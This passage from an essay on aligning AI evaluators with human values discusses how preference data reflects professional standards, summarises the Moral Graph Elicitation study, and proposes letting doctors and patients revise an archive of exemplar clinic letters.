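A doctor may have no settled view on whether a warm but vague letter is better than a cold but precise one. To test whether she thinks they are equally good, an engineer can make a small improvement to the warm letter, such as correcting a clumsy sentence, and ask her to compare them again. If she thought they were equal, she should now prefer the warm one. If she still can't choose, no pair of numbers represents her view. A test that forces her to choose will record an arbitrary choice, and she will just seem inconsistent to the engineer.

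Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think numeric rewards can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another, such as planning a trip or buying groceries. A routine cholesterol letter is probably such a task, but a letter about a serious diagnosis may not be, because honesty and kindness can conflict there in ways that no fixed weighting captures.

The preference data that people already supply can also be interpreted as judgments about a standard, rather than reports of what annotators themselves want overall. An annotator who says which answer is more helpful or less harmful is usually judging how well it meets a standard for answers of that kind. Similarly, a doctor who signs a letter judges that it is acceptable as a letter to a patient. On this interpretation, an archive of such letters is evidence about a professional standard, and an evaluator is a rough estimate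 of that standard.

This interpretation suits exemplars because they no longer have to reveal how much the doctors value each letter. But it makes the constraints on the doctors more important. The letters met the standard that was possible with six minutes and a template, and perhaps nobody would defend that standard if asked. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the standard to be negotiated by everyone with a stake in the outcome, including patients in the clinic's case. After they agreed, the clinic would still need a way to choose between thousands of drafts, so a learned score remains useful as a summary of the standard, even if it isn't what the clinic ultimately cares about.

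### Asking people for their values directly

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) ask people what they pay attention to when they make a choice, instead of asking for their preferences. They count a criterion as a value only if it matters to the person for its own sake. When someone picks a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, looking for a place where they can talk closely expresses a value, but checking that the restaurant is open doesn't.

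They tried their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, with 500 Americans who were representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. It had four main steps:

1. Each participant chose one of three difficult questions to an AI assistant. In one, a Christian girl asked for advice about an abortion. The others concerned a child who refuses to do homework and the weapons carried by the January 6th rioters.
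2. A GPT-4 chatbot interviewed the participant about what the assistant should consider, and summarised the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit.
3. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser.
4. When a majority agreed that one value was wiser than another in a given context, the researchers linked the two in a graph.

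The cards are more specific than ordinary words for values. For example, "honesty" can become one card about matching claims to the evidence and another about saying things that feel true to oneself. About 97% of participants arrived at a card, and the whole process took a median of 15 minutes. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links.

Of the participants asked, 89.1% felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, even when others had judged another value wiser. There was also some sign that relevant experience influenced the ranking. People who had had or considered an abortion most often named the value "Informed Autonomy". As more participants' judgments came in, this value rose in a ranking that gave extra weight to values judged wiser than other highly ranked ones, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This result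 covers only one value on one question, so it is weak evidence that the method finds expertise in general.

These figures mostly measure approval, and people can approve of a description that doesn't predict their choices, as Wojtowicz and colleagues found with movies. Participants also chose cards written for other questions about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2% of the time). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise, but overly broad cards would give the same result. GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change would look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which may have influenced the answers, as the researchers acknowledge.

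The study also did not train a model. To train one, the researchers suggest finding the highest-ranked value for each context and having people or a language model rate answers against it. This rating method would also be an evaluator, so it would need to pass the same three tests. The clinic could still use the interview. Fifteen minutes with each doctor might reveal why they put reassurance before the numbers, and the engineer could then check whether an evaluator agrees with the doctors more often when its prompt includes that explanation.

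### Letting people challenge the exemplars

Klingefjord and colleagues warn that it is hard to ensure that a set of demonstrations represents human values. The problem is less serious if the people affected can change the set. An archive of approved letters could work a little like case law, where an old decision guides new ones until a court overrules it. Any doctor could ask to withdraw a letter or replace it with a better one, giving a reason. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that such judgments are evidence about a standard, correcting the archive is as ordinary as correcting any other faulty data.

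Revisions would also give the engineer better data. If the doctors replace 30 letters, each old letter and its replacement form a real comparison for the same patient, and the doctors' reason for the change shows what made the difference. The engineer would then refit the evaluator and repeat the ranking test, because deleting a letter from the archive doesn't change an evaluator already trained on it.

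Klingefjord and colleagues write that court opinions have a precision that voting lacks, but that such processes are usually elitist. Similarly, an archive that only doctors can revise will reflect only doctors' standards, so patients need a way to object too. They can point to a phrase that frightened or confused them, but they will find it harder to object to what a letter leaves out. A letter without an appointment date may seem clear to a patient who doesn't know there is an appointment.
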